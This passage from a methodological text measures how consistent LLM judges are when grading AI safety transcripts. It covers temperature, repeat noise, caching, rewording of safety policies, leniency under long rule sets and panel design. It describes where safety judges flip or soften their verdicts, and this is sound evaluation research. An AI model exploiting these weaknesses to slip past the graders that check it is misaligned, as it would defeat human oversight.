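Before the draw, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales them all to sum to 1. Suppose a grader that outputs only a verdict answers "violation" 55% of the time and "acceptable" 45% of the time at temperature 1. It will answer "violation" 60% of the time at temperature 0.5, 88% of the time at 0.1, and always at zero, although the model's assessment of the transcript is the same at every temperature.

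A gauge study at temperature zero would therefore find no repeat noise on this transcript, or on one where the grader favoured one verdict by 99% to 1%. Twenty calls at temperature 1 would easily distinguish the two, splitting about 11 to 9 on the first and agreeing almost unanimously on the second. The analyst can also mistake the hidden uncertainty for reproducibility variation, because rewording the prompt can easily change a 55–45 verdict.

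If the grader writes an explanation before its verdict, its verdict at temperature zero may differ from the one it gives most often when sampled. Suppose the explanation can open in three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and the first leads to "violation" while the other two lead to "acceptable". The grader would answer "acceptable" in 60% of sampled runs, but at temperature zero it would always choose the most likely opening and answer "violation".

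LLM judges can change their verdicts between runs even at temperature zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judge models compare saved answers with a reference answer, ten times each at temperature zero, always in the same order. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, two runs of the same judge disagreed on an average of 4.9% of comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet's rate reached 9.7% on another benchmark. All the judges ran on the same cloud platform, so the forty-fold range on Arena-Hard comes from the models or from how the platform serves each of them. Ayyagari suspects batching and similar causes but did not isolate them.

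### How much repeated scores vary

*The Coin Flip Judge?*, by Abel Yagubyan, tested two small OpenAI judge models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 questions from ten categories, including coding, writing and ethics. Each question had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The judges picked the better answer in each pair 50 times at temperature 1. They also scored every answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

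Yagubyan's *flip rate* is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.6% and exceeded 20% on 28% of the questions. Ayyagari uses the same term for the chance that two runs disagree, which is larger. If a judge picks answer A 80% of the time, Yagubyan's flip rate is 20% and Ayyagari's is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%.

The 13.6% is not a typical figure for a grader in late 2026. Both judges are old models, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and GPT-4.1-mini from April 2025. Yagubyan also deliberately chose closely matched answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, and calls the result a stress test. The order of the two answers was random on each trial. A deterministic judge that always picked the first answer would therefore switch between them about half the time, so some of the flips may be order effects.

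The same doubt applies to the paper's results at temperature zero, where the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the API, but shuffled order could explain some of them, including those on the one question that stayed at 50%. Ayyagari's study kept the order fixed, so it is cleaner evidence that noise persists at temperature zero.

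For the 1-to-10 scores, the paper reports *intraclass correlations* (here, the reliability of a single score) of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These values are low partly because the chosen cases were so similar, like the ten nearly identical cylinders. A single score had a repeat standard deviation of about 0.60 points, which is modest on a ten-point scale, but nearly all the answers deserved about a 9. With the same noise and the invented grader's case variance of 3.20, reliability would be 3.20 / (3.20 + 0.36) = 0.90.

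*Rating Roulette* tested three open-weight judges with three identical runs each. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when one verdict dominates. If 95% of cases get the same label, two raters assigning labels at random in those proportions will agree 90.5% of the time. When the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they picked the better of two conversations, alpha was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations.

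More recent judges can be much more repeatable. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), four 2026 models at their highest reasoning settings each scored 18 simulated counselling sessions three times. The sessions were in Japanese, with one AI system as the counsellor and another as the client. The judges used 1-to-5 scales for overall quality and for four skills from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. In the table, "change talk" is what a client says in favour of changing, and "sustain talk" is what the client says against it. The figures are intraclass correlations for a single run.

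| Criterion | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Cultivating change talk | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Empathy | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Overall quality | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Softening sustain talk | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Claude Opus 4.8's repeat scores varied by similar amounts on sustain talk and partnership. The published means and standard deviations imply repeat standard deviations of roughly 0.24 and 0.19 points. Its reliability coefficient was much lower on sustain talk (0.33) than on partnership (0.90) because its sustain-talk scores differed less between sessions. They were nearly all close to 4, while its average partnership score was 2.0 for one type of counsellor and about 3 for the other two. The simulated clients rarely resisted change, so the counsellors had little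 sustain talk to soften. With only 18 sessions, the 0.33 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.63.

A low intraclass correlation can result from either a noisy grader or a uniform set of cases. Reporting the repeat standard deviation in points next to it lets readers tell which.

### Most of the noise sits in a few cases

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the two judges had average flip rates of 13.3% and 13.9%, but medians of only 4% and 6%. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 of the 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 10. At the other extreme, one question had a flip rate of 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because the judges could also declare a tie. The two judges weren't always unstable on the same questions. On the two ethics questions, GPT-4o-mini was perfectly consistent, while GPT-4.1-mini had an average flip rate of 27%.

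Ayyagari's results show the same pattern. Over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and within that group two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives the overall average disagreement rate of 4.9%, which describes neither the stable comparisons nor the unstable ones. Few of the unstable comparisons had only one run that differed from the rest, and half split 7 to 3 or closer.

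The repeat variance in a gauge study is also an average, and it can hide differences between transcripts. The invented grader's repeat variance of 0.40 could come from 16 transcripts with a variance of 0.10 and 4 with a variance of 1.60. The study would report a repeat standard deviation of 0.63 points, which is twice the true figure for the 16 clear transcripts (0.32) and half the true figure for the 4 difficult ones (1.26). If a release depends on a score of at least 7, the difficult transcripts may well be the ones that score close to 7.

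Some graders, called *decision models*, return a probability with each choice, which helps to identify these cases in advance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran one of them, Jev, five times on the same material. On RiceChem, one of its test sets, about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, all on items whose average probability was between 40% and 60%. Luna, an LLM judge in the same paper, judged 82 items twice and gave the same verdict both times on only 71. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 comparisons twice to each of five decision models. Four made the same choice every time and the fifth did so 96% of the time, though most of the probabilities moved slightly. Evaluators who use a cut-off to turn such probabilities into verdicts should expect flips close to it.

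Unstable cases matter less when scores are totalled over hundreds of cases, because the flips largely cancel out. Ayyagari found that no candidate model switched between beating the reference and losing to it across the ten runs. This averaging doesn't help a reviewer who has to decide whether one particular transcript shows a dangerous behaviour.

### Majority votes over repeated calls

The obvious remedy is to call the grader several times and take the majority verdict. Its value depends on how close the case is. If there are two possible verdicts and the calls are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance that the majority matches the grader's more common verdict:

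| Share of calls that give the more common verdict | 1 call | 3 calls | 11 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 63% |

When a grader gives one verdict 55% of the time and the other 45%, it takes about 270 calls for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the more likely verdict. The near-even split is more informative than which verdict wins, so it makes sense to record both.

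Yagubyan's data follow this pattern. A single call matched the majority result of all 50 calls 86.6% of the time. Three calls were enough for about 90% agreement on average, and 11 for 95%. On the 15 questions with flip rates of at least 10%, it took 15 calls to reach 90%, and 50 were too few for 95%.

Voting can also bring a grader closer to human judgement. On the summaries in *Rating Roulette*, a majority of three runs raised balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3. Turning sampling off gave 58.4%, 69.3% and 79.2%. *Rating Roulette* concludes that this hurts performance, though the evidence is weak because none of the drops is larger than the standard deviation between single runs. There is stronger evidence that voting beats a single deterministic run. However,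 a majority vote only recovers the grader's usual verdict, even when that verdict is wrong.

Measuring a grader's average noise takes far fewer repeats per case than settling a close verdict, because the average draws on every case. *Rating Roulette* tried up to ten runs, and its agreement figures did not differ significantly from those with three. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reruns identical requests to measure each judge's baseline "jitter", and counts only flips above that baseline as an effect of rewording the safety policy. Going from three reruns to six changed the estimated jitter by at most 0.4 percentage points.

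Three calls are not enough to find the unstable cases. A case whose verdicts split 80–20 has a 52% chance of looking unanimous after three calls and an 11% chance after ten. Yagubyan recommends 5 to 10 calls for every case, then 20 to 50 for the ambiguous ones. The second round adds few calls if most cases are clear.

### Stored answers make the noise read as zero

All of this assumes that the judge model runs on every call. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand's study of 350,000 judgements, some calls never reached the model. The requests went through a gateway, a service that forwards them to the companies hosting the models, and the gateway answered repeated requests with the stored response. As a result, 99.8% of the repeats were at first byte-identical, and the measured repeat variance was zero.

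In the invented study of three configurations, this fault would leave three copies of one score in each cell, which is no better than a design without repeats. Percent GRR would stay about the same, so it wouldn't reveal the fault. But the ANOVA would assign the repeat noise to the interaction, and the evaluator would conclude that repeated calls are useless. The error would be worse in a study of a single configuration, because the noise would be counted as real differences between transcripts and reliability would be calculated as 1.00.

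Anand found the fault because the study logged a response identifier for every call, and a stored answer carries the same identifier as the original. At temperature 1, comparing the text is a rougher test, because two long explanations that match byte for byte are almost certainly one explanation returned twice. At temperature 0, the grader could have generated the same text twice, so the identifiers are needed to distinguish a stored answer from a real repeat.

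It is safer to switch off *response caching*, which reuses stored answers, before the study begins, as *Reliability without Validity* (2026) did when comparing 21 judge models. *Prompt caching* is harmless here because it reuses only the processing of the input text, and the model still writes a new answer. Ayyagari suggests adding a meaningless string to each request so that no stored answer matches. This works, but the requests are then no longer identical, and the string itself could change the grade in a close case.

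Ayyagari took no such precaution. Some verdicts changed between runs, so the platform can't have been storing every answer, but it may have stored some. The study's flip rates are therefore lower bounds, including Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 0.13%, which makes it look almost perfectly repeatable.

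## Reproducibility across prompt wordings and judge models

The three invented configurations could differ in prompt wording, judge model or both, so an evaluator can't tell what to fix from their reproducibility variance of 0.40. A few extra paraphrases will help if wording causes most of the variance, but the evaluator has to pay for more judge models if the models cause it. A crossed study, in which every judge model runs every wording, can separate the two causes.

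### The model with two factors

Six terms now replace the configuration term and its interaction:

score = overall mean + case + wording + judge + case-by-wording + case-by-judge + wording-by-judge + case-by-wording-by-judge + repeat error

In symbols, Yᵢᵥⱼₖ = μ + Cᵢ + Wᵥ + Jⱼ + (CW)ᵢᵥ + (CJ)ᵢⱼ + (WJ)ᵥⱼ + (CWJ)ᵢᵥⱼ + Eᵢᵥⱼₖ, where Yᵢᵥⱼₖ is the kth score that judge j gives to case i under wording v. The shares in the table come from Kishore's simulated scores.

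| Term | What it means in practice | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Some transcripts score higher than others under every configuration | 67.5% |
| Wording | One wording lowers every judge's scores on every transcript | 3.3% |
| Judge | One judge model is harsher throughout | 4.8% |
| Case by wording | One wording lowers the scores of some transcripts only | 3.2% |
| Case by judge | One judge rates a particular transcript worse than the other judges do | 9.5% |
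| Wording by judge | One wording makes one judge harsher and another more lenient | 0.5% |
| Case by wording by judge | One judge marks down one transcript under one wording | 4.5% |
| Repeat error | The same judge, wording and transcript give a different score | 6.7% |

The simpler model's configuration variance combines the wording, judge and wording-by-judge variances. Its case-by-configuration interaction variance combines the case-by-wording, case-by-judge and case-by-wording-by-judge variances.

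Suppose an evaluator averages each transcript's scores over w wordings, j judges and r repeats of each pairing, which takes w × j × r calls. The error variance left in the average is

[Var(W) + Var(CW)] / w + [Var(J) + Var(CJ)] / j + [Var(WJ) + Var(CWJ)] / (w × j) + Var(E) / (w × j × r)

Averaging scores divides the variance from each source by the number of separate draws from that source. Three judges give three draws of judge harshness, no matter how many times each one scores the transcript. Extra repeats reduce only the variance from repeatability, the variation between scores when the same judge grades the same transcript with the same prompt.

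### How repeats can agree at .93 when reliability is .74

Kishore generated the scores from chosen variance components, so the shares above don't describe any real judge model. They do show how checking only for agreement across repeated runs can mislead. The reliability of a single score is only .74 when a different wording or judge could equally well have been used. Yet each of the 12 configurations gave consistent scores across five runs, with a Krippendorff's alpha between .91 and .94, and most researchers would consider that excellent and check no further.

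The figures of .93 and .74 are both correct, but they count different variance as signal. A judge that misreads a response under one wording will tend to misread it again on the next run, so the repeat check counts that error as a real property of the response. Its signal is the case variance plus the three case interactions, or 1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 = 1.367. Adding the repeat variance of 0.108 gives a total of 1.475, and 1.367 / 1.475 = .93. For scores that would hold up under another configuration, only the case variance of 1.089 is signal, and 1.089 / 1.475 = .74.

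The reliability of .74 leaves out the wording, judge and wording-by-judge terms because they shift every response equally and so don't affect the ranking. They do matter when the score has to clear a fixed cut-off, and including them lowers reliability to .67. The corresponding percent GRR is 57%, whereas a study of repeats alone would have given 27%.

By the averaging formula, using one wording on three judges takes three calls per response and gives a reliability of .87, while four wordings on one judge take four calls and give .84. Four wordings on three judges take 12 calls and give .93. Making each of those calls five times, for a total of 60, raises reliability only to .94.

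### Which rewordings count as the same grader

A rewording is admissible if it leaves the criterion unchanged. It may reorder the score descriptions, give the judge a different role or phrase the request differently, but it may not change the scale, what counts as a violation or how serious a violation has to be. Kishore advises fixing the rubric first and having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before scoring begins.

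*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* uses a stricter procedure to check rewrites of safety policies. Three annotators compare each rewrite with the original on six points: the strength of the obligation, what it covers, its exceptions, the burden of proof, the default verdict and how much risk triggers a violation. The rewrite passes only if all three find all six unchanged. Replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" passes, but "should avoid" fails because it weakens the obligation. Moving the exceptions into a section at the front passes. Putting the conditions for "safe" before those for "unsafe" fails because it can change the default verdict on borderline evidence.

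An inadmissible wording can outweigh every other source of variation in the study. When the same researchers deliberately switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. A gauge study that mixed the two policies would report a very large wording component, even though the judges were only following their instructions.

An added criterion, such as the penalty for a preachy tone mentioned earlier, is easier to spot than a smaller mistake. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report withdrawing an earlier version of their benchmark for prompt sensitivity. One of its templates had reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated every judge's apparent disagreement.

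Changes to the output format are harder to judge, and Kishore allows them while Messing doesn't. Möller and Ostermann (2026) report that the same model gives systematically different scores when a 1-to-5 rating becomes a true/false label, so changing the scale amounts to changing the grader. Asking for the same rating in JSON, a structured text format, keeps the scale but can change how many replies the software can read. Messing had this problem with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam graded with an answer key. One of the five prompt wordings omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off. Messing excluded that wording, and the remaining prompt terms explained 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised that share to 70%. A format change is therefore admissible only if it keeps the same scale and doesn't change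 the rate of unreadable replies.

Reproducibility is hardest to achieve when a judge can read a rule either alone or as part of a long rule set. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues compared the two in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (November 2026), using 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In one case, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The AI system answers that it is generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without recommending that the parent consult a doctor. As the judge, Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when its prompt contained only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violations when the prompt contained all 57 rules.

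When the judges were inconsistent, they were almost always more lenient under the longer rule set, and every model tested became more inconsistent as the set grew. Clearer rules and further training of the judge helped, but prompts that asked for structured reasoning didn't reliably do so.

The two prompts would probably pass the six-point comparison as equivalent because the rule's text is identical in both, but they shouldn't count as two wordings of one grader. Leniency grows with the length of the rule set, so an average over several lengths would depend on which lengths the analyst picked. The gauge study should use the rule set that the grader will use in practice, and any study of length should treat it as a separate factor. Evaluators can also avoid the problem by having the judge check one requirement at a time. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such graders, with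 a correct label for every requirement and several prompt variants for testing stability.

### A sample of judges or a fixed panel

Admissible wordings are easy to treat as a sample, since anyone could write more of them. For judge models, the evaluator has to choose between a random sample and a fixed panel. A fixed panel is enough to support "Our three judges score this transcript about 7," but the evaluator has to treat the judges as a random sample to support "A competent grader would score it about 7," because that claim is about judge models in general.

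The choice between a sample and a fixed panel can change the figures a lot even though the scores stay the same. In Kishore's design with four wordings and three judges, reliability rises from .93 to .98 when the judges are treated as fixed. In the running example, suppose each of the three configurations scores a transcript once. The average has a percent GRR of 27.7% if the configurations count as a sample. If they count as a fixed panel, 0.10 of the interaction variance becomes signal, as in the restricted model, and the panel's overall harshness becomes a constant. Only the repeat noise of 0.40 / 3 = 0.13 remains as error, and percent GRR falls to 19.7%.

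Fixing other factors, such as the task, also raises estimated reliability. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* estimates the reliability of one AI rater's score on one email-writing task at .65 if only that task is of interest, and at .29 if it represents other tasks that students might have been given.

A fixed panel suits a benchmark that comes with its own judges, as the first version of AILuminate did. The study's findings apply only to that panel, so replacing a retired judge model means repeating the study. Treating judges as a sample is safer when readers will compare results from laboratories that use different judges.

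Many judge models are related, and related models tend to behave alike. The study of the Chinese exam treated its seven AI raters as a sample, though four were versions of ChatGPT. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges from only eight developers, one of which supplied seven. When they allowed for judges sharing a developer, their standard errors grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and two of their four effects no longer clearly exceeded the minimum size they had set as meaningful.

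Reliability estimates also depend on how the population of judges is defined. *Ask Which, Not How Good* used nine judges, including a deliberately weak one, an outdated one and a second copy of a model served by another route. Without those three, the highest reliability a single judge could reach on MT-Bench rose from 0.60 to 0.80. A study that treats judges as a sample should therefore state in advance which models are eligible.

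### The AILuminate decomposition

Messing gives the most useful variance decomposition for a real safety benchmark. Four AI systems answered 36 AILuminate prompts, which gave 141 usable responses. Three judges scored each response under five wordings of the judge prompt, with eight repeats. Messing calls the judges a fixed factor, because evaluators choose them deliberately, but still counts the differences between them as error.

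The results are shares of the variance of the benchmark's *average*, not of a single verdict. In an average over many responses, the formula also divides every term that involves the case by the number of cases. Multiplying each published share by its divisor gives a rough idea of how large that source is in a single verdict:

| Source | Share of the variance of the average | Divisor | Size in a single verdict (judge = 1) |
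|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% | 3 | 1 |
| Case | 20.8% | 141 | 22 |
| Case by judge | 16.7% | 141 × 3 = 423 | 54 |
| Wording by judge | 12.4% | 5 × 3 = 15 | 1.4 |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% | 5 | under 0.02 |
| Repeat noise | under 0.5% | at least 16,920 | large, but not recoverable from the share |

Differences in the judges' overall harshness are the largest source of variation in the average, though in a single verdict they are tiny next to the judges' disagreements about particular responses. Those disagreements mostly cancel over 423 combinations of response and judge, but differences in harshness are averaged over only three judges. Adding responses to the benchmark doesn't reduce the variation from harshness.

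Repeat noise almost disappears from the average for the same reason, but Messing notes that it is a large component for individual responses. Someone who reads "under 0.5%" as proof that repeated calls always agree could badly misjudge the risk that a reviewer will act on one wrong verdict.

The figure for wording alone is just as easy to misread, because it covers only the effect that a wording has on all three judges together. The wording-by-judge share of 12.4% means that the wordings pushed different judges in different directions. These shifts partly cancel in a panel, but not for an evaluator with one judge and one prompt. In a single verdict, the wording-by-judge component is 1.4 times the judge component, so this evaluator's overall result depends at least as much on the chosen wording's effect on that particular judge as on the judge's general harshness.

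Estimates from three judges are imprecise, but the main result doesn't depend on any one judge. The three judge-related terms together make up 73% of the variance of the average, and between 68% and 83% after dropping any one of the judges.

Messing also projects that moving from one judge and one wording to three of each, on the same 141 responses, would cut the standard error of the average by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats, would cost 120 times as much as the single call and gain only another 5%. At no extra cost, an evaluator could cut the standard error by 9% by scoring fewer responses with more judges.

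### Where wording matters more

Bellibatlu and colleagues found substantial wording effects when they gave each of their judges 880 items from four tasks. Each judge saw every item twice under one wording and twice under another, so the researchers could compare its agreement across wordings with its agreement under the same wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same 1-to-5 rating for a summary's coherence 99.8% of the time when the wording stayed the same, and 79.2% when it changed.

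| Task | Type of verdict | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | Rating from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Factual accuracy | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Preferred response | One of two | 4.5 points |
| More relevant passage | One of two | 3.4 points |

Much of the large effect on coherence comes from the rating scale. Most disagreements on the full scale were by only one point, and collapsing the ratings into high and low reduced the loss to 7.4 points. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger judges weren't consistently more stable.

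These results don't contradict Messing's figure of under 0.5%. Any of the four terms that involve wording could make a judge change its verdict after a rewording. Messing's figure covers only one of those terms, and it measures that term's effect on an average rather than on a single verdict. If a new wording flips 3% of verdicts to unsafe and another 3% to safe, the benchmark's average doesn't change, but 6% of the transcripts change category.

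Nobody independently checked whether the paired instructions in *JudgeSense* ask for the same judgement. People did check the policy rewrites in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, and the rewrites still had noticeable effects on safe/unsafe verdicts. Four small models judged transcripts of AI agents under the original policy and its approved rewrites. Moving the exceptions to the front flipped 2.7% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts beyond its repeat noise, 6.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, 6.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. In one case, a judge that had called a transcript unsafe on every repeat changed its verdict because of an exception irrelevant to the transcript.

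The rewrites affected different transcripts for different judges. For every pair of judges, fewer than a fifth of the transcripts that flipped for either judge flipped for both. In the model, much of this effect is the three-way interaction of case, wording and judge, which a mixed panel averages out well.

The one frontier model in that study, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no flips beyond its repeat noise. The newest judges may be much less sensitive to wording, though one model on one policy is weak evidence. The ranking of the small judges depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest wording effect under the main policy and the largest under a second one, so evaluators can't reuse a wording component estimated with someone else's rubric.

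Temperature complicates these comparisons. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.6-27B on 40 comparisons under 48 wordings, four times in each order of the two answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate at which two calls with the same prompt disagreed from 35% to 0.6%, but raised the component due to wording from 0.011 to 0.054.

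Near-ties can produce this pattern. If a rewording moves a judge from 55–45 in favour of answer A to 45–55, the mix of verdicts barely changes at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 the verdict flips every time. *JudgeSense* ran all but one of its judges at temperature 0, and the study of safety policies used temperature 0 throughout. This probably makes wording look more important relative to repeat noise than it would at higher temperatures.

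Too few repeats can also exaggerate wording effects. If two wordings both give 50–50 verdicts, two calls to each will often produce different counts by luck. Feng and colleagues tested this by sending Qwen identical prompts under different labels, so the true wording effect was zero. With two repeats, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041, and subtracting the repeat noise brought it to −0.005. Qwen had also looked more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3, but the same correction reversed the order. A gauge study's ANOVA already subtracts repeat noise, but a simple count of changed verdicts doesn't.

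### Averaging repeats or configurations

The invented grader has a case variance of 3.20, a configuration variance of 0.10, an interaction variance of 0.30 and a repeat variance of 0.40. Suppose the evaluator is limited to three calls per transcript. Averaging three repeats of one configuration leaves an error variance of 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.40 / 3 = 0.53, while averaging one call to each of three configurations leaves (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.27. Percent GRR compares each design's error with the spread of its averaged scores, whose variance is 3.20 plus the error variance.

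| Scores in each average | Error variance | Percent GRR |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.80 | 44.7% |
| Three repeats of one configuration | 0.53 | 37.8% |
| Unlimited repeats of one configuration | 0.40 | 33.3% |
| One call to each of two configurations | 0.40 | 33.3% |
| One call to each of three configurations | 0.27 | 27.7% |
| Three repeats of each of three configurations | 0.18 | 22.9% |
| One call to each of nine configurations | 0.09 | 16.4% |

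One call to each of two configurations is as good as an unlimited number of calls to one. With nine calls per transcript, calling nine configurations once each is also better than calling three configurations three times each.

These figures assume that the configurations differ in both wording and judge. Suppose the judge and its interaction with the case account for 0.30 of the 0.40 reproducibility variance, and wording and its interaction with the case account for the other 0.10. Three wordings on one judge then leave a variance of 0.30 + 0.50 / 3 = 0.47, a percent GRR of 35.7%, which is only slightly better than three plain repeats. Three judges with one wording leave 0.10 + 0.70 / 3 = 0.33, or 30.7%. Reaching 27.7% with three calls requires three judges, each with a different wording.

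The study has to cross wordings with judges to find out which of them causes the variation. For routine scoring, it is then better to pair each judge with a different wording, which averages over both without adding calls. With Kishore's variance components, three such pairs give a reliability of .89, compared with .87 for one wording on three judges and .88 for two wordings crossed with two judges, which takes four calls.

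Averaging can also bring verdicts closer to human opinion. On 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, Messing averaged results across three judges and five prompt wordings. Agreement with the human vote rose from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated each answer from 1 to 5, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they chose between the answers directly. The individual scores are still worth keeping, because a transcript on which the judges strongly disagree deserves a closer look.

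Averaging across judges can't remove errors that all the judges share, and studies that check judges against correct labels find many such errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges on its panel were wrong together on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. The panel carried as much information as 2.18 independent judges.

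*SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, calculates this *effective number of votes* as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judge configurations and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With 21 configurations and a correlation of 0.36, the result is about 2.6, and adding more configurations with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.8. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt for a judge already in use.

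For some tasks, averaging ratings across models and prompts may leave most of the error in place. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils went on to learn. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the mismatch, and combining the models' ratings increased the mismatch.

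## Which variation counts as signal

Every percent GRR calculated so far for the invented grader uses a case variance of 3.20. That variance depends on which 20 transcripts the evaluator chose, so another choice would give the same grader a different percent GRR.

### One grader, three sets of transcripts

Suppose the evaluator repeats the study with transcripts that are more alike, and the case variance falls from 3.20 to 0.80. The same grader still has an error variance of 0.80, so reliability drops from 0.80 to 0.80 / 1.60 = 0.50, and percent GRR rises from 44.7% to 70.7%. In a third set, half the transcripts are blatant violations that deserve a 2 and half are harmless replies that deserve a 9. The case variance is then 12.25, which makes the same grader look fairly precise.

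| Transcripts | Case variance | Error standard deviation | Reliability | Percent GRR | Distinct categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 70.7% | 1 |
| Original | 3.20 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 44.7% | 2 |
| Two extremes | 12.25 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 24.8% | 5 |

With a real grader the contrast would probably be larger, because repeated scores tend to agree best on clear-cut cases.

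The error standard deviation, which Stanford AIMS Lab calls the standard error of measurement, is the same in every row. If a paper reports both the reliability and the standard deviation of the scores, readers can calculate the error standard deviation by multiplying the scores' standard deviation by √(1 − reliability). For the original set, this is 2.00 × √0.20 = 0.89 points.

iSixSigma's *case study use category resolution to assess gage rr results* describes two factory gauge studies in which engineers reached the wrong conclusion because they had chosen unsuitable parts. According to the case study, a wider range of parts raises the number of distinct categories even though the gauge is no better.

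*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how strongly a reliability figure can depend on the cases being graded. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. Zhu calculated a standard reliability coefficient for checklists, which is high when answers that satisfy one point tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free answer key. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. A judge with twice the error rate could get almost the same coefficient if the answers were more varied.

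Zhu therefore objects to a rule in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* that a reliability below 0.7 is a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. That paper calculates reliability differently, but the result still depends on the spread of the samples. With a cut-off like this, the invented grader would pass on the original transcripts and fail on the similar ones. Zhu recommends publishing the spread of the cases with any reliability figure and, where correct labels exist, calculating the same statistic on the labels.

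### Sampling transcripts when nearly all are acceptable

A gauge study has to estimate how much ordinary cases differ, so there is good reason to choose them at random. Martz and Smith (2014), in *How Does Standard Gage R&R Measure Up?*, compared ways of choosing ten parts by simulating 1,000 studies of each, using a gauge with a true percent GRR of about 24%. With random parts, the estimates were right on average but varied so much that about a quarter of the studies would have wrongly failed the gauge. Spacing the parts evenly across the tolerance range made the gauge pass every time, because ten such parts had about four times the variance of ordinary production. Using eight random parts plus one from just outside each tolerance limit also made the results useless.

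Random selection works worse for safety transcripts, because violations are rare. Suppose that 5% of a system's replies are violations that deserve about a 3, the rest deserve about a 9, and the variance within each group is 0.30. The invented grader, with its error variance of 0.80, scores 20 replies drawn at random. The result depends mostly on how many violations happen to be among them:

| Violations in the sample | Chance | Expected case variance | Percent GRR |
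|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.30 | 85% |
| One | 38% | 2.10 | 53% |
| Two | 19% | 3.71 | 42% |

Kappa and other agreement statistics that correct for chance are unstable on rare violations for much the same reason.

The evaluator can avoid this by estimating the two variances from different transcripts. The case variance should come from a large random sample of routine transcripts, perhaps 2,000, each scored once by a randomly chosen configuration. If those scores have a variance of 2.81, subtracting the error variance of 0.80 leaves 2.01 for the cases, and percent GRR is 53%. For established gauges, Martz and Smith similarly advise taking the part variation from production records instead of from ten parts.

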